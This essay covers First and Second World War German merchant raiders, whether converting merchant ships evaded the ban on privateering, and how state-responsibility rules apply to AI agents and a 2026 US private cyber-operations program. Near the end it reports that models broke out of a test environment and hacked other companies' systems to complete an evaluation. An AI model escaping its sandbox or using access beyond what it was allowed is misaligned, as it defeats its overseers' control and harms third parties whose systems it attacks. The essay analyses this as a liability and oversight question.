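The *Kormoran* began as the *Steiermark*, a new Hamburg America Line freighter that had completed only its sea trials when war broke out. The navy took it over, hid its guns behind counterweighted hull plates and fake cargo hatches, and commissioned it in October 1940 under a regular officer, Theodor Detmers, with a crew of about 400. It left Germany in December, disguised first as a minesweeper and then as a Soviet freighter, the *Vyacheslav Molotov*. On paper it easily met the 1907 conditions.

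Detmers had orders to leave American ships alone because the United States was neutral, and for two weeks they were the only ships he saw. On 6 January 1941 he stopped a Greek freighter, the *Antonis*. Germany was not yet at war with Greece, but the ship carried British machine guns and 4,800 tons of Welsh coal, so he took off its crew and sank it. By November the *Kormoran* had sunk ten merchant ships in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans and captured an eleventh.

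On 19 November 1941, off Western Australia, the *Kormoran* met the Australian cruiser *Sydney*. Its captain, Detmers, turned away and pretended to be a Dutch freighter, the *Straat Malakka*. He hoisted the freighter's signal letters where they were hard to read and radioed, as a frightened merchant captain would, that a suspicious ship was near. The *Sydney* came within a mile. According to the Western Australian Museum's *Battle with the HSK Kormoran*, the *Sydney* signalled the two middle letters of the *Straat Malakka*'s secret sign and then asked for the rest. Detmers did not know them. He had the Dutch flag lowered, raised the German ensign and opened fire.

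The *Kormoran*'s first accurate salvos hit the *Sydney*'s bridge and gun control, and a torpedo struck near the bow. The *Sydney* fired back and damaged the *Kormoran* so badly that its crew scuttled it that night. All 645 people on the *Sydney* died, while most of the Germans survived, so the only witnesses to the minutes before the battle were Germans, who had reason to conceal what happened.

For decades Australians argued over whether Detmers had broken the rules. *The Engagement*, a chapter from an inquiry that parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade held 57 years after the battle, lists theories that the *Kormoran* fired under the Dutch flag, flew a Norwegian one, or pretended to surrender under a white flag. The committee found the German account feasible but did not settle the question of the flag, and remarked that by then it made no difference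 to the outcome.

Searchers found both wrecks in 2008, and underwater photographs of them narrowed the argument. A commission under the former judge Terence Cole then questioned 77 witnesses and compared the damage with the German account. The Western Australian Museum's *The Cole Inquiry* reports that in July 2009 he found that the two matched, apart from a claim about the *Sydney*'s torpedoes, and that the theories of unlawful deceit had no substance. The Strategist's *HMAS Sydney’s unknown sailor identified, but mysteries remain* reports his conclusion that the German ensign was flying before the first shot and that the change of flags took 8 to 15 seconds.

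Some people still disagree. According to an article from the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the *Kormoran* began with a torpedo while the Dutch flag was still up, and Detmers had practised such attacks before the cruise. The *Kormoran* had two underwater tubes that could have fired unseen, but they worked only at less than 3 knots, and in the museum's account both ships were making about 14.

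Wrecks can show where a shell or torpedo struck but not which flag was flying at the time, so Cole relied on the survivors for that. Eleven of them told the inquiry that the ensign went up before the guns fired and that there was no white flag. According to The Canberra Times' *Kormoran survivors told truth*, Cole suggested that if the wrecks proved them truthful about the damage, there was a good argument that they were truthful about everything else. This is sensible but a little generous, because a man might describe the shelling accurately and still distort the one detail that could have put his captain on trial. The German account is probably right, and there is no good evidence for any of the alternatives.

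Even if Detmers kept every rule, the naval ensign served very little of article 2's purpose. Neutral and enemy captains needed the marks to know which ships had the powers of a warship, and a flag that appears 8 to 15 seconds before the shells comes too late for them to act on it.

Disguise also gave genuine merchant ships a reason to fear their own side's cruisers. The *Sydney*'s captain, Joseph Burnett, had to choose between shelling a possibly friendly ship from a distance and moving close to identify it. The parliamentary committee heard that the Admiralty had repeatedly advised close inspection, and that senior officers had implicitly criticised another Australian captain for using too much ammunition on suspicious ships from a distance. Cole nevertheless blamed Burnett's judgement. The *Sydney* kept a chart of the ships it could expect to meet, and the supposed *Straat Malakka* was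 not on it, but Burnett still decided that the ship looked innocent.

### The trial of Hellmuth von Ruckteschell

The best-known prosecution of a raider captain was that of Hellmuth von Ruckteschell, who had commanded the *Widder* in 1940 and the *Michel* in 1942. A British military court in Hamburg tried him in May 1947. The UN War Crimes Commission's report, *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell*, sets out five charges over four merchant ships. None of the charges concerned disguise, the flags his ships flew, or whether they were warships.

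The prosecution accused von Ruckteschell of firing on two ships after they had given up. In July 1940 the *Davisian* stopped and acknowledged the *Widder*'s signal, but the *Widder* kept firing for another fifteen minutes and wounded eight or ten men as they tried to leave. Von Ruckteschell said he had seen men running to the gun. The court convicted him over the *Davisian* but acquitted him over the *Empire Dawn*, which the *Michel* attacked at night in September 1942, because that ship had kept moving, had not put its lights on, and had signalled only with a torch that the Germans might not have seen.

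The charges about survivors were more serious. One night in August 1940 the *Widder* attacked a Norwegian tanker, the *Beaulieu*, which stopped and switched on its lights. Von Ruckteschell wrote in his log that he saw about twenty men in a boat, fired on the tanker's deck again at close range, and afterwards lost sight of the boat. "One cannot and may not worry about boats and wounded at night," he wrote. He left after two and a half hours without picking anyone up. The survivors were about 1,200 miles from the nearest shore, and an Allied ship found them five and a half days later.

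The *Widder* set the *Anglo-Saxon* on fire with its first salvo on 21 August 1940, and the *Widder*'s light guns kept firing long after the order to stop. Only two men reached land, after 70 days in an open boat. One of them swore in an affidavit that the raider had also shot at the boats, but he could not attend the trial, and the prosecutor dropped that charge because he did not want to rely on one absent witness.

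The court convicted von Ruckteschell over the *Davisian*, the *Beaulieu* and the *Anglo-Saxon* and sentenced him to ten years. The reviewing officer did not confirm the finding on the *Beaulieu* and cut the sentence to seven. Two naval experts, one British and one German, had testified that they too would not have lowered boats or used searchlights that night, which may have counted in his favour. He died in prison in 1948.

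The prosecutor did not charge him with attacking merchant ships without warning, though he had done it to all four. The defence argued that Britain had turned its merchant ships into warships by arming them and making them part of its naval intelligence network. This test would have been very different from that of the 1907 convention, under which guns do not make a merchant ship a warship unless its government takes responsibility for it. The commission's commentary left open whether such ships were warships. It concluded that an armed merchant ship with a radio could be open to attack without warning, but that the attacker then had to use no more force than necessary and try to rescue the crew as soon as the ship had stopped.

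Those duties applied to any warship, so the charges could have been the same if the *Widder* had been a purpose-built cruiser. The rule on looking after the shipwrecked came from another Hague convention of 1907, and the rule against sinking a merchant ship before its crew was safe came from a 1930 naval agreement that covered both surface ships and submarines.

### British liners and German submarines

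Britain converted many more liners than Germany did, but used them mainly for patrols and convoy escort. They sailed as warships, normally without disguise. They were large, old-fashioned targets and fared badly when they met a raider.

The Admiralty describes two such fights in the South Atlantic, both with the ship later identified as the *Thor*. On 28 July 1940 the raider opened fire on a second *Alcantara*, of 22,000 tons, from 2,000 yards beyond the range of the liner's guns. A hit near the engine room slowed the *Alcantara*, and the raider got away. On 5 December the *Carnarvon Castle* was outranged by 3,000 yards and was shelled for about twenty minutes before it could reply. It took 27 direct hits but reached Montevideo. The *Thor* sank a third liner, the *Voltaire*, the following April.

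Submarines did much more harm to trade than raiders in both wars. The ten raiders that the Admiralty counted for 1914 to 1918 sank 427,433 tons, or 3.3 percent of all merchant shipping lost. Submarines sank roughly 11 million tons, about twenty-five times as much. In the second war, according to official totals in Hansard, German converted raiders accounted for 129 ships of 800,611 tons. With the Japanese raiders, the total was about 837,000 tons, or just under 4 percent of Allied and neutral losses. Submarines accounted for about 14.7 million tons, more than seventeen times as much.

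The gap between submarines and surface craft was smaller early in the war. By the winter of 1940–41 submarines had sunk about 2.55 million tons, and surface craft of every kind about 464,000. At the end of 1941 the Admiralty put the converted raiders' share of all losses at 7.3 percent. By then the raiders had sunk about three-quarters of the tonnage they would sink in the whole war, and three of the seven identified raiders had been lost.

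The raiders still look effective beside Germany's regular surface warships, which took 78 merchant ships of 392,162 tons in the second war, less than half the raiders' tonnage. Ten German raiders sank about 80,000 tons each, while the more than 1,100 submarines Germany commissioned cannot have averaged much over 13,000. But a raider needed a crew of about 400 and a typical submarine fewer than 50, so the submarines probably sank more per sailor.

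Warships also had to search for the raiders, an effect that tonnage figures do not measure. In July 1940 a radio bearing suggested that a raider was heading for the South Atlantic, and Rear-Admiral Harwood moved the cruiser *Hawkins* and the *Alcantara* hundreds of miles to meet it. Eight days after the first report he learned that the signal had come from a submarine.

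## Whether conversion defeated the ban on privateering

No private owner sent out the German raiders of the two world wars, and their captains took orders from a navy. But most of the raiders had been merchant ships until shortly before they began attacking merchant shipping, and Germany was the successor of Prussia, an original signatory of the Declaration of Paris, which makes the ban on privateering look ineffective. People have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts, partly because they disagree about what the ban was for.

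### The charge of evasion

In 1870 France protested that the Prussian volunteer navy defeated the ban on privateering in the Declaration of Paris. Higgins thought the 1907 Hague conditions had answered this charge, but he still wrote that volunteer navies raised "delicate questions as to the evasion of the Declaration". He also reported a view in many continental states that joining the Declaration had been far from advantageous. The two observations are probably connected, since a government that regrets giving up privateers has a reason to look for a substitute.

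The charge came back in 1898, when Baden-Powell attacked conversion in *The Times*, and at The Hague in 1907, when Brazil's delegate warned of an indirect revival of privateering. It was loudest in 1911. Wilson's article *Declaration of London* took its attack on conversion from T. Gibson Bowles's book *Sea Law and Sea Power*. According to another press report with the same title, Vice-Admiral Sir Hedworth Lambton told a shipping dinner in February that merchantmen would be able to claim every immunity as non-combatants and then "turn pirate" whenever they liked. In May Lord Charles Beresford asked whether Britain would treat ships converted at sea as pirates if it caught them. McKenna replied that the government would decide when the occasion arose (Hansard, 1911).

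McKenna also argued that the admirals' memorial against the Declaration of London deserved less weight. He told the Commons on 29 June that 65 of the 120 signatories then on the list had become admirals only after retiring, and that another 27 had never served in the rank. After further deductions, he counted eleven admirals of real experience. According to Hansard, George Wyndham answered that eleven such opinions were still worth hearing, and that serving officers had little opportunity to disagree with the government in public. Wyndham made the stronger argument, but the exchange has no bearing on whether the admirals were right about conversion.

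Behind the rhetoric was a serious argument that conversion could have much the same effects as privateering. A merchant captain cares little about who signed the raider's papers. In 1812 an armed private ship could take his vessel, and after 1856 a converted liner could do the same, perhaps days after coaling beside him in a neutral port. The liner's owner could receive a subsidy and a charter fee, and the 1907 conditions did not bar him from a share of the prizes. And if naval discipline was the main difference between a Prussian volunteer and a privateersman, a state could have put its privateers under naval discipline and carried on much as before.

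Hattendorf explains that American merchant ships could easily become privateers, and that together they were the country's main strategic weapon against Britain. Conversion could restore that weapon. Crawford describes an 1890 war plan in which Mahan called for arming every American merchant ship that was fast enough and sending them all against the enemy's trade. Mahan hoped the enemy would scatter its fleet to protect its shipping, so that the American battle fleet could attack what remained. Privateers could have carried out such a plan almost as well. The United States had never joined the Declaration, so Mahan's plan did not evade the ban, but a signatory could have adopted the same plan with converted cruisers.

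### Private war for profit

Defenders of conversion said that the ban targeted private war for profit, and that a ship under naval command is not fighting a private war. The objection to private war for profit is older than the Declaration. In a 1782 essay, Benjamin Franklin argued that ending the prospect of booty would remove one incentive to go to war. In 1820 the Massachusetts Peace Society asked Congress to abolish privateering and condemned the man who goes to sea "to shed blood for no other ends than private gain" (quoted in Crawford).

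The same petition shows a difficulty with the defence. If private gain was the objection to privateering, it applied to navy crews too, because they received prize money. The petitioners suggested that the navy stop paying it, and admitted that, to be consistent, they should also have asked for merchant ships to be safe from the navy. They left these points aside because they thought privateering the greater evil.

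The defence is also historically doubtful. Hattendorf writes that some people saw the ban as the end of a barbaric practice, while others saw it as a way to stop smaller nations from doing major damage. British ministers were mainly in the second group. They had no great objection to profit, and British naval officers also made money from prizes. The evasion charge therefore fits Britain's motive for the ban better than the defence does, although the defence is closer to the ban's wording.

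The wording helps the defence only if private ownership does not make a ship a privateer. Leikin's *The Prostitution of the Russian Flag* (2017) reports that Georg Friedrich de Martens, in his *Essay on Privateers* (1795), began his definition with private ownership of the vessel and the explicit consent of a sovereign. A chartered liner has a private owner and sails with its government's consent, so on a literal reading it might count as a privateer. But Martens was distinguishing privateers from pirates, who had no sovereign's consent. His definition was not meant to distinguish them from warships and is a poor guide to that boundary.

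Russia had to distinguish privateers from naval officers in the 1790s. Lambros Katsonis had raided Mediterranean trade under the Russian flag during Russia's war with the Ottoman Empire. Senior officials, acting privately, had provided his first funds. The government later helped to get him out of jail, paid toward his debts and tried to bring him into state service. After the war, Catherine II set up a commission to hear the claims of merchants and raiders, and most of its more than 170 cases depended on whether Katsonis had been a privateer or a naval officer. Leikin shows that the commission heard witnesses on his conduct and based its answer on its view of his moral character.

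Russian law was designed to make privateers legitimate without giving the government obligations to them or on their behalf, so the government could use a raider without being liable for what it did. Article 1 of Hague Convention VII closed off that option for converted ships, because a state that wanted a warship's rights for its steamer had to accept responsibility for it. Russia had already had to accept such responsibility in 1904, when it released the *Malacca* and could not disclaim the *Peterburg*, which had seized it. The best argument for defenders of conversion is that it let a state use merchant ships as raiders only if the state gave up much of what had made privateers convenient.

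It also answers the argument about naval discipline. A state could have put its privateers under naval orders, officers and punishments, but their owners could then no longer have sent them where they could make the most money. They would have stopped being privateers in the sense that mattered to the neutral merchants who complained.

Higgins's judgement that the 1907 conditions had dispelled any doubt about privateering's return therefore seems right on the narrow point of letters of marque. Norman Bentwich, an English barrister who supported the Declaration of London, agreed that the conditions "sufficiently distinguish" converted ships from the privateers of a century before. But Higgins wrote in 1909, before anyone had used the conditions in a war. He expected the unsettled questions of where ships could convert, and for how long, to cause "strained relations" as soon as a naval war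 began. That was too pessimistic, since in 1915 the United States simply interned the *Kronprinz Wilhelm*, which had converted at sea, and the main wartime quarrels between Germany and neutral governments were about submarines.

### Why the ports mattered

Lemnitzer argues in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to it, an explanation that depends less on definitions. Privateers needed ports where they could sell their prizes, because a prize burned at sea earned their backers nothing. A navy can burn a prize and still achieve its aim of depriving the enemy of the ship.

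Closing neutral ports therefore hurt a raider sailing for profit far more than one sailing for a state. This would explain why privateers disappeared while converted raiders remained in use, and why the raiders of the world wars sank most of the ships they caught.

The American Civil War is a partial test. The Confederacy was outside the Declaration and licensed privateers, but in June 1861 Britain barred both sides from bringing prizes into its ports, and the Union navy was blockading Confederate ports. Confederate privateering soon faded. The Confederacy did far more damage with a few naval cruisers, which burned most of the ships they caught. The most famous, the *Alabama*, left Liverpool in 1862 looking like an unarmed merchant ship and received its guns, naval commander and commission near the Azores. The Confederacy was free to use privateers, yet it got better results from something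 close to conversion at sea, eight years before the Prussian decree.

The case doesn't prove Lemnitzer's point, because the Union blockade might have been enough by itself. The neutral rule also didn't single out privateers, since Britain shut out the prizes of warships as well. But the case does suggest that privateering was already failing as a business, and that states would have turned to naval raiders whether or not lawyers approved.

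### How many ships

If conversion had brought privateering back, we would expect many converted raiders. Britain commissioned about 1,800 vessels as privateers between 1793 and 1815, according to David Starkey's data, which Leikin cites. The table compares this with the American figure for the War of 1812 and the official counts of raiders in the world wars.

| Raiders | Period | Number | Rough average per year of war |
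|---|---|---|---|
| British privateers | 1793–1815 | about 1,800 | 85 |
| American privateers | 1812–1815 | more than 600 | more than 200 |
| German converted raiders | 1914–1918 | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| German, Italian and Japanese converted raiders | 1939–1945 | 15 | 2 or 3 |

The gap is very large, but part of it is misleading. Many British ships with a licence were probably ordinary traders whose owners wanted the right to keep any prize they took. The ships of 1812 were also much smaller than later ones. At a generous guess of 300 tons per prize, the roughly 1,470 prizes of the American privateers come to about 440,000 tons. Nine German raiders took about 800,000 tons in the Second World War. Each converted raider could therefore do far more damage than a privateer, although it was attacking a much larger world fleet.

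State command explains much of the fall in the number of raiders. Under the old system, private investors decided how many to send out, and the fleet grew for as long as they expected a profit, at little cost to the treasury. A converted raider used the navy's money, officers and guns, so the naval staff had to choose it over other uses for them. In both world wars the German navy came to prefer submarines.

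Guns were the most serious material limit in 1914, when most of the liners on Germany's list could not reach the guns meant for them. Coal came second, and it was a limit that sailing privateers had not faced. Crews probably mattered least, since ten raiders with about 400 men each needed only 4,000 sailors, which a large navy could find.

Joseph Choate, an American delegate at The Hague, had expected such limits to be even tighter. Crawford reports that he argued in 1907 that warships had become too specialised for merchant ships to replace them, and that no great navy could spare costly cruisers for "the paltry pursuit of merchantmen scattered over the seas". Choate was wrong about conversion, since a freighter with six old guns could stop other freighters. He was also wrong to think that great navies would not pursue merchant ships, though they mostly used submarines to do it.

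The small numbers are decent evidence that conversion did not restore privateering on its old scale, but weaker evidence that the ban was the reason. Steam, steel hulls and more expensive guns would have made private raiding a bad investment anyway, and neither Spain nor the United States licensed any privateers in 1898, although both were free to. The ban may well have only sped up a decline that had other causes.

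### The warship definition after 1945

The 1907 conditions outlasted the converted merchant ships they were written for. Article 8 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas requires a warship to belong to a state's naval forces and carry the external marks of its country's warships. Its commander must hold a government commission and appear in the Navy List, and its crew must be "under regular naval discipline".

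Crawford calls this the definition that the Hague conference used, which is slightly loose. The 1958 text keeps the conditions on marks, commander and crew almost unchanged, but it replaces "direct authority, immediate control and responsibility" with the simpler requirement that the ship belong to the naval forces. It also drops the duties to observe the laws of war and to announce a conversion. Dropping them was reasonable, because they suit a rule about wartime conversions better than a general definition, but the definition no longer requires a government to announce that a merchant ship has become a warship.

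The change in the conditions' purpose matters more than the change in their wording. In 1907 they decided whether a former merchant ship could stop and search neutrals. In 1958 they became the test for every warship, converted or purpose-built, mainly so that states would know which ships were immune on the high seas from the jurisdiction of every country but their own. This removed the grounds for the American complaint of 1907 that article 5 singled out former merchant ships. It also means that a ship's earlier use, and where and when it changed status, do not affect whether it meets the definition.

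Article 29 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the 1958 definition with small changes. It refers to a state's armed forces instead of its naval forces, and to the "appropriate service list or its equivalent" instead of the Navy List, so a ship run by another armed service can qualify.

If a warship's crew mutinies, takes control of the ship and commits acts that would be piracy by a private ship, both conventions also treat those acts as a private ship's. The flag and the entry in the official list do not protect the crew once the state has lost command. The 1907 articles have no rule for a warship that stops obeying its government.

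The United States had refused to sign Hague Convention VII, but on 12 April 1961 President Kennedy lodged its ratification of the 1958 convention with the United Nations. Crawford notes that nobody remarked on the change at the time. He traces it to 7 December 1941, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. That afternoon the navy received orders to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which made merchant ships targets. After that the United States could no longer insist on the safety of private property at sea, so it had no reason to keep the right to use privateers.

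The American renunciation is only implied. The 1958 definition excludes privateers from warships but does not forbid states to license them. The Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque, and Crawford points out that a later act of Congress authorising privateers would override the treaty in American law. Other states could still complain of a breach, and they would have a good case for refusing such a ship any of a warship's rights.

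### What states avoided and what held

Conversion let states get around the part of the ban that Britain cared about most. Britain had wanted to stop weaker naval powers from turning their merchant ships against British trade, and Germany used its merchant ships this way in both world wars. Replacing privateers with converted raiders also did not clearly make people on merchant ships safer. Privateers profited from capturing ships in good condition, and prize courts examined their conduct. Captains of converted raiders usually had orders to destroy ships, and courts seldom reviewed the sinkings in any useful way.

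The ban on privateering held. No belligerent seems to have issued a letter of marque in either world war, and Crawford writes that privateering ceased to be a matter of international concern after 1907. The converted raiders of both wars had naval commanders, and governments were responsible for what the ships did. At von Ruckteschell's trial, for example, the court judged him as a naval officer without having to ask whether he was one.

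Critics who call conversion an evasion can fairly complain that the Declaration prohibited so little, but they have a much weaker case that states broke it. Germany took over its raiders, crewed them with its own sailors and gave them their orders, so they were not privateers under a new name. A government that announced a conversion and added the ship to its list of warships without taking real command would be a harder case, but the raiders of the two world wars include no example of this.

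## When present law treats an outside actor as the state's own

A converted cruiser had a naval flag and a listed commander, so it was usually clear which government was responsible for it. States also use outsiders who have neither, and lawyers apply the rules of attribution to decide whether an outsider's act counts as the state's own. The standard statement of these rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply most of their rules on attribution as customary law.

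### The main rules

Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its ministries, police and armed forces. An organ includes any person or body that has that status under the state's own law, so a government can create one by passing a statute. According to the commission's commentary, the word "includes" means that a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that really acts as one of its organs by denying it that status.

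Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise some governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. A privateer would probably have come under this rule, since a letter of marque let a private captain exercise a belligerent's right of capture. Under article 7, the state answers for its organs and for these delegates even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. That rule conflicts with the aim of the Russian officials of the 1790s, who wanted to use a raider without being liable for it.

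Article 8 covers a person or group, with or without official status, that in fact acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. Article 11 covers conduct that the earlier rules do not reach, if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own".

### Nicaragua and Tehran

The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's suit against the United States. Nicaragua blamed the United States for abuses by the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. It still did not attribute the abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that American officials had "effective control" of the particular operations in which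 the abuses took place. The court also considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect one of its organs, and found that American support was crucial but that the dependence was not complete.

The court still held the United States responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours and attacking ports and oil installations through agents it paid and directed. It also held that arming and training the contras was itself an unlawful intervention. A state that does not control a proxy may avoid liability for what the proxy does, but it remains liable for the help it gives.

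In 1999, in the *Tadić* case, judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". However, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the commission's commentary keeps to the *Nicaragua* standard.

The court's 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran concerns a state that adopted conduct it had not ordered. Militants overran the United States embassy on 4 November 1979. The judges found no proof that the militants were acting for the Iranian state then, though Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. On 17 November Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. The court held that this approval, together with the decision to prolong the occupation,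 turned the occupation and the detention of the hostages "into acts of that State" and made the militants Iran's agents.

Iran made the militants' occupation its own policy. Under article 11, adoption does not require proof that the state controlled the people whose acts it adopts, so Iran did not have to enrol the militants or put an officer in charge of them. Approval alone would not be enough, since governments often welcome things they had no part in. Adoption made Iran responsible for the occupation itself as well as for failing to prevent it.

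### AI systems under the same rules

Recent writers disagree about how these rules apply to AI, mostly because they have different systems in mind. Nayak and colleagues consider a state that uses its own autonomous cyber weapon. They argue that article 4 easily settles the matter, because a military cyber command is a state organ and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine performed the act. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, add that lawyers who turn to article 8 here make their case harder, since they then have to prove that the state controlled the particular operation. That seems right, since a navy is responsible for the ships its mines sink even though nobody aims a mine.

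Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by contrast, describes the acts of AI agents as "not directly attributable to a state" and suggests that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. This is too broad as a general statement. The articles do not make foreseeability a condition of attribution, though a particular treaty may require it. The statement fits much better if the agent belongs to a private company, or to nobody in particular, and its only link to the state is that it runs on computers there. For that case, the Just Security piece relies on a different rule, that states arguably have a duty to take care that agents on their territory do not cause harm abroad. Iran was in roughly this position in the first days of the hostage crisis, when it was responsible for its own failure to act but not yet for the militants' actions.

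The table applies the rules to several relationships between a state and an AI agent.

| Relationship | Rule | Does the agent's conduct count as the state's? |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces run the agent | Article 4 | Yes, and probably even if the agent departs from its instructions |
| A private operator uses the agent to exercise public powers that the law gives it | Article 5 | Yes, while it acts in that capacity |
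| A private company runs the agent on the state's specific instructions | Article 8 | Yes, for the operations the state ordered |
| The state supplies electricity, computers and protection but gives no orders | None | Probably not, but the state may break its own duty of care |
| The state declares the agent's acts to be its own | Article 11 | Yes, as far as the declaration goes |

Article 8 is hard to apply to an AI agent that nobody runs, because the article refers to "a person or group of persons" and an AI agent has no legal personality. Lawyers would have to look for a human or a company behind the agent. Article 11 poses less of this problem, since it covers "conduct" without specifying whose.

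Nayak and colleagues also propose treaty language under which a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for the harm the system causes within its authorised limits, even if no human chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that the system scored above a threshold for human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits.

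The control score is a weighted average of five ratings between 0 and 1. They measure how well the state understands the system (weight 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to step in (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). The threshold is 0.875 if the most civilian-looking of the possible targets has an 85 percent chance of being civilian, and 0.98 if it is certainly civilian. The highest score among eleven past operations is 0.66, for Volt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, so on these ratings no state would have qualified for the defence.

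Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and ratings are illustrative. A bigger worry is that the defence might weaken the present law. The proposal would let a state excuse itself by showing that a well-controlled machine broke its orders, whereas article 7 gives a navy no such excuse when a well-trained sailor breaks his.

Attribution also needs evidence. Malik and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, according to which tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough by itself to attribute it to that government. The records showing who authorised an operation are normally secret, and none has surfaced for Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If a government openly declared an agent its own, other states could hold it responsible without tracing anything.

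### The American program of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum that lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups as agents of the federal government, without letters of marque. The companies may secretly break into computer systems to collect information ("surveillance" operations) and may disrupt or destroy systems and data ("effects" operations).

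A company signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. It may then gather information about threats, including through commercial agreements with private firms, and propose an operation. Two executive directors, one from each department, review every proposal and must give "written approval and direction" before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit the damage to the privacy of those affected, and report immediately to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that manages the program. The departments may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

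The government's theory is that these companies are contractors doing federal law enforcement work. They need that status because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime but exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) reports that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for such an agency.

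Several lawyers broadly accept the government's description. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) treats the program as specialised contracting rather than a licence for private companies to "hack back". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said at a panel that the memorandum creates no new legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) also reports his view that companies may lose powers by joining, since some laws that let a private provider protect its own systems do not cover a provider acting for the government. He thought the companies were "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

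International law is fairly clear when an operation goes as planned. If a company carries it out on written federal instructions, article 8 applies and the United States is responsible. The contras never had such specific orders, at least on the evidence before the court.

The answer is less clear when a company exceeds its authority. If the companies count as delegates with public powers under article 5, the United States remains responsible. If they come only under article 8, responsibility depends, according to the commission's commentary, on whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and on whether the state still had effective control. In either case, American contract law may leave the company to bear the cost. Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision under which a contractor cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct that the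 government did not order or authorise.

AI agents make this problem more likely. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude them, and describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked other companies' systems to complete a narrow evaluation task. OpenAI had not intended this and had taken steps to prevent it. If a company's agent did something similar during a federal operation, the duty to stop and report might begin only after the damage was done. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that bypasses human oversight is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could face considerable liability. That may hold under American law, but a foreign government whose hospital went offline would have a decent argument that the United States had chosen both the company and the target.

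The program's operating procedures, which should settle some of these questions, were due within 60 days, on 11 October. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment and protections for companies. In late November, Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Defense* news page still listed no report that the procedures were out. The procedures have to conform to a classified annex, so the government may have finished them without publishing them, but there is no public sign that it met the deadline.

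### Devin Lynch and the bond

Devin Lynch, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, rejects the government's theory. In an essay for Aspen Digital, he argues that the bond shows the companies are licensees rather than agents of the state: "Governments command their agents. They bond their licensees." Ordinary contractors post performance bonds too, but those guarantee that the government receives what it paid for. In his view, the $1 million bond regulates how a company uses force at a distance from the state, as the bonds of American privateers did from 1776.

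Lynch also objects on constitutional grounds. The power to grant letters of marque belongs to Congress, and a House bill to revive them for cyberspace has been in committee since August 2025. He believes the President has achieved much the same result by directive.

The bond is weaker evidence than Lynch suggests. The departments can choose whether to require it, and a company forfeits it for any breach of contract, which could include failing to deliver. If the bond were enough to make a company a privateer, the program's legal character would change whenever an official waived it. The rest of the arrangement also differs from a privateer's. Lynch acknowledges that the companies take no prizes and that officials approve operations one at a time, whereas a privateer with a letter of marque could chase any enemy merchant ship it met.

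Lynch's argument about supervision is much better. Signing off on an operation beforehand is not the same as commanding it, and the memorandum leaves the company to judge whether its operation is about to cause deaths, notice when something has gone wrong, stop, and report itself. Hague Convention VII required "immediate control" of a converted ship, with a commissioned commander aboard. The memorandum provides for government supervision and operational control but does not expressly require a federal officer to run an operation or watch it live. The unpublished procedures could add such a requirement, which would defeat most of his case.

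It also matters who chooses the targets. Companies propose the operations, partly based on information from commercial partners, and Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not indicate whether or how the government will pay them. A company could have a strong interest in going after a group that robbed one of its paying clients. Officials can refuse a proposal, which is more than a customs officer could do to a privateer at sea, but refusal would then be their main form of control.

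### Groups with official status

The memorandum also defines the companies' permitted targets as foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or works wholly on such a government's orders. Officials must presume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes one.

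Official status can therefore shield a group. A government might openly enrol a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, as a unit of its interior ministry. The intelligence on the gang's status would then presumably be clear, and the companies could no longer lawfully target the gang, even if it kept doing exactly what it did before.

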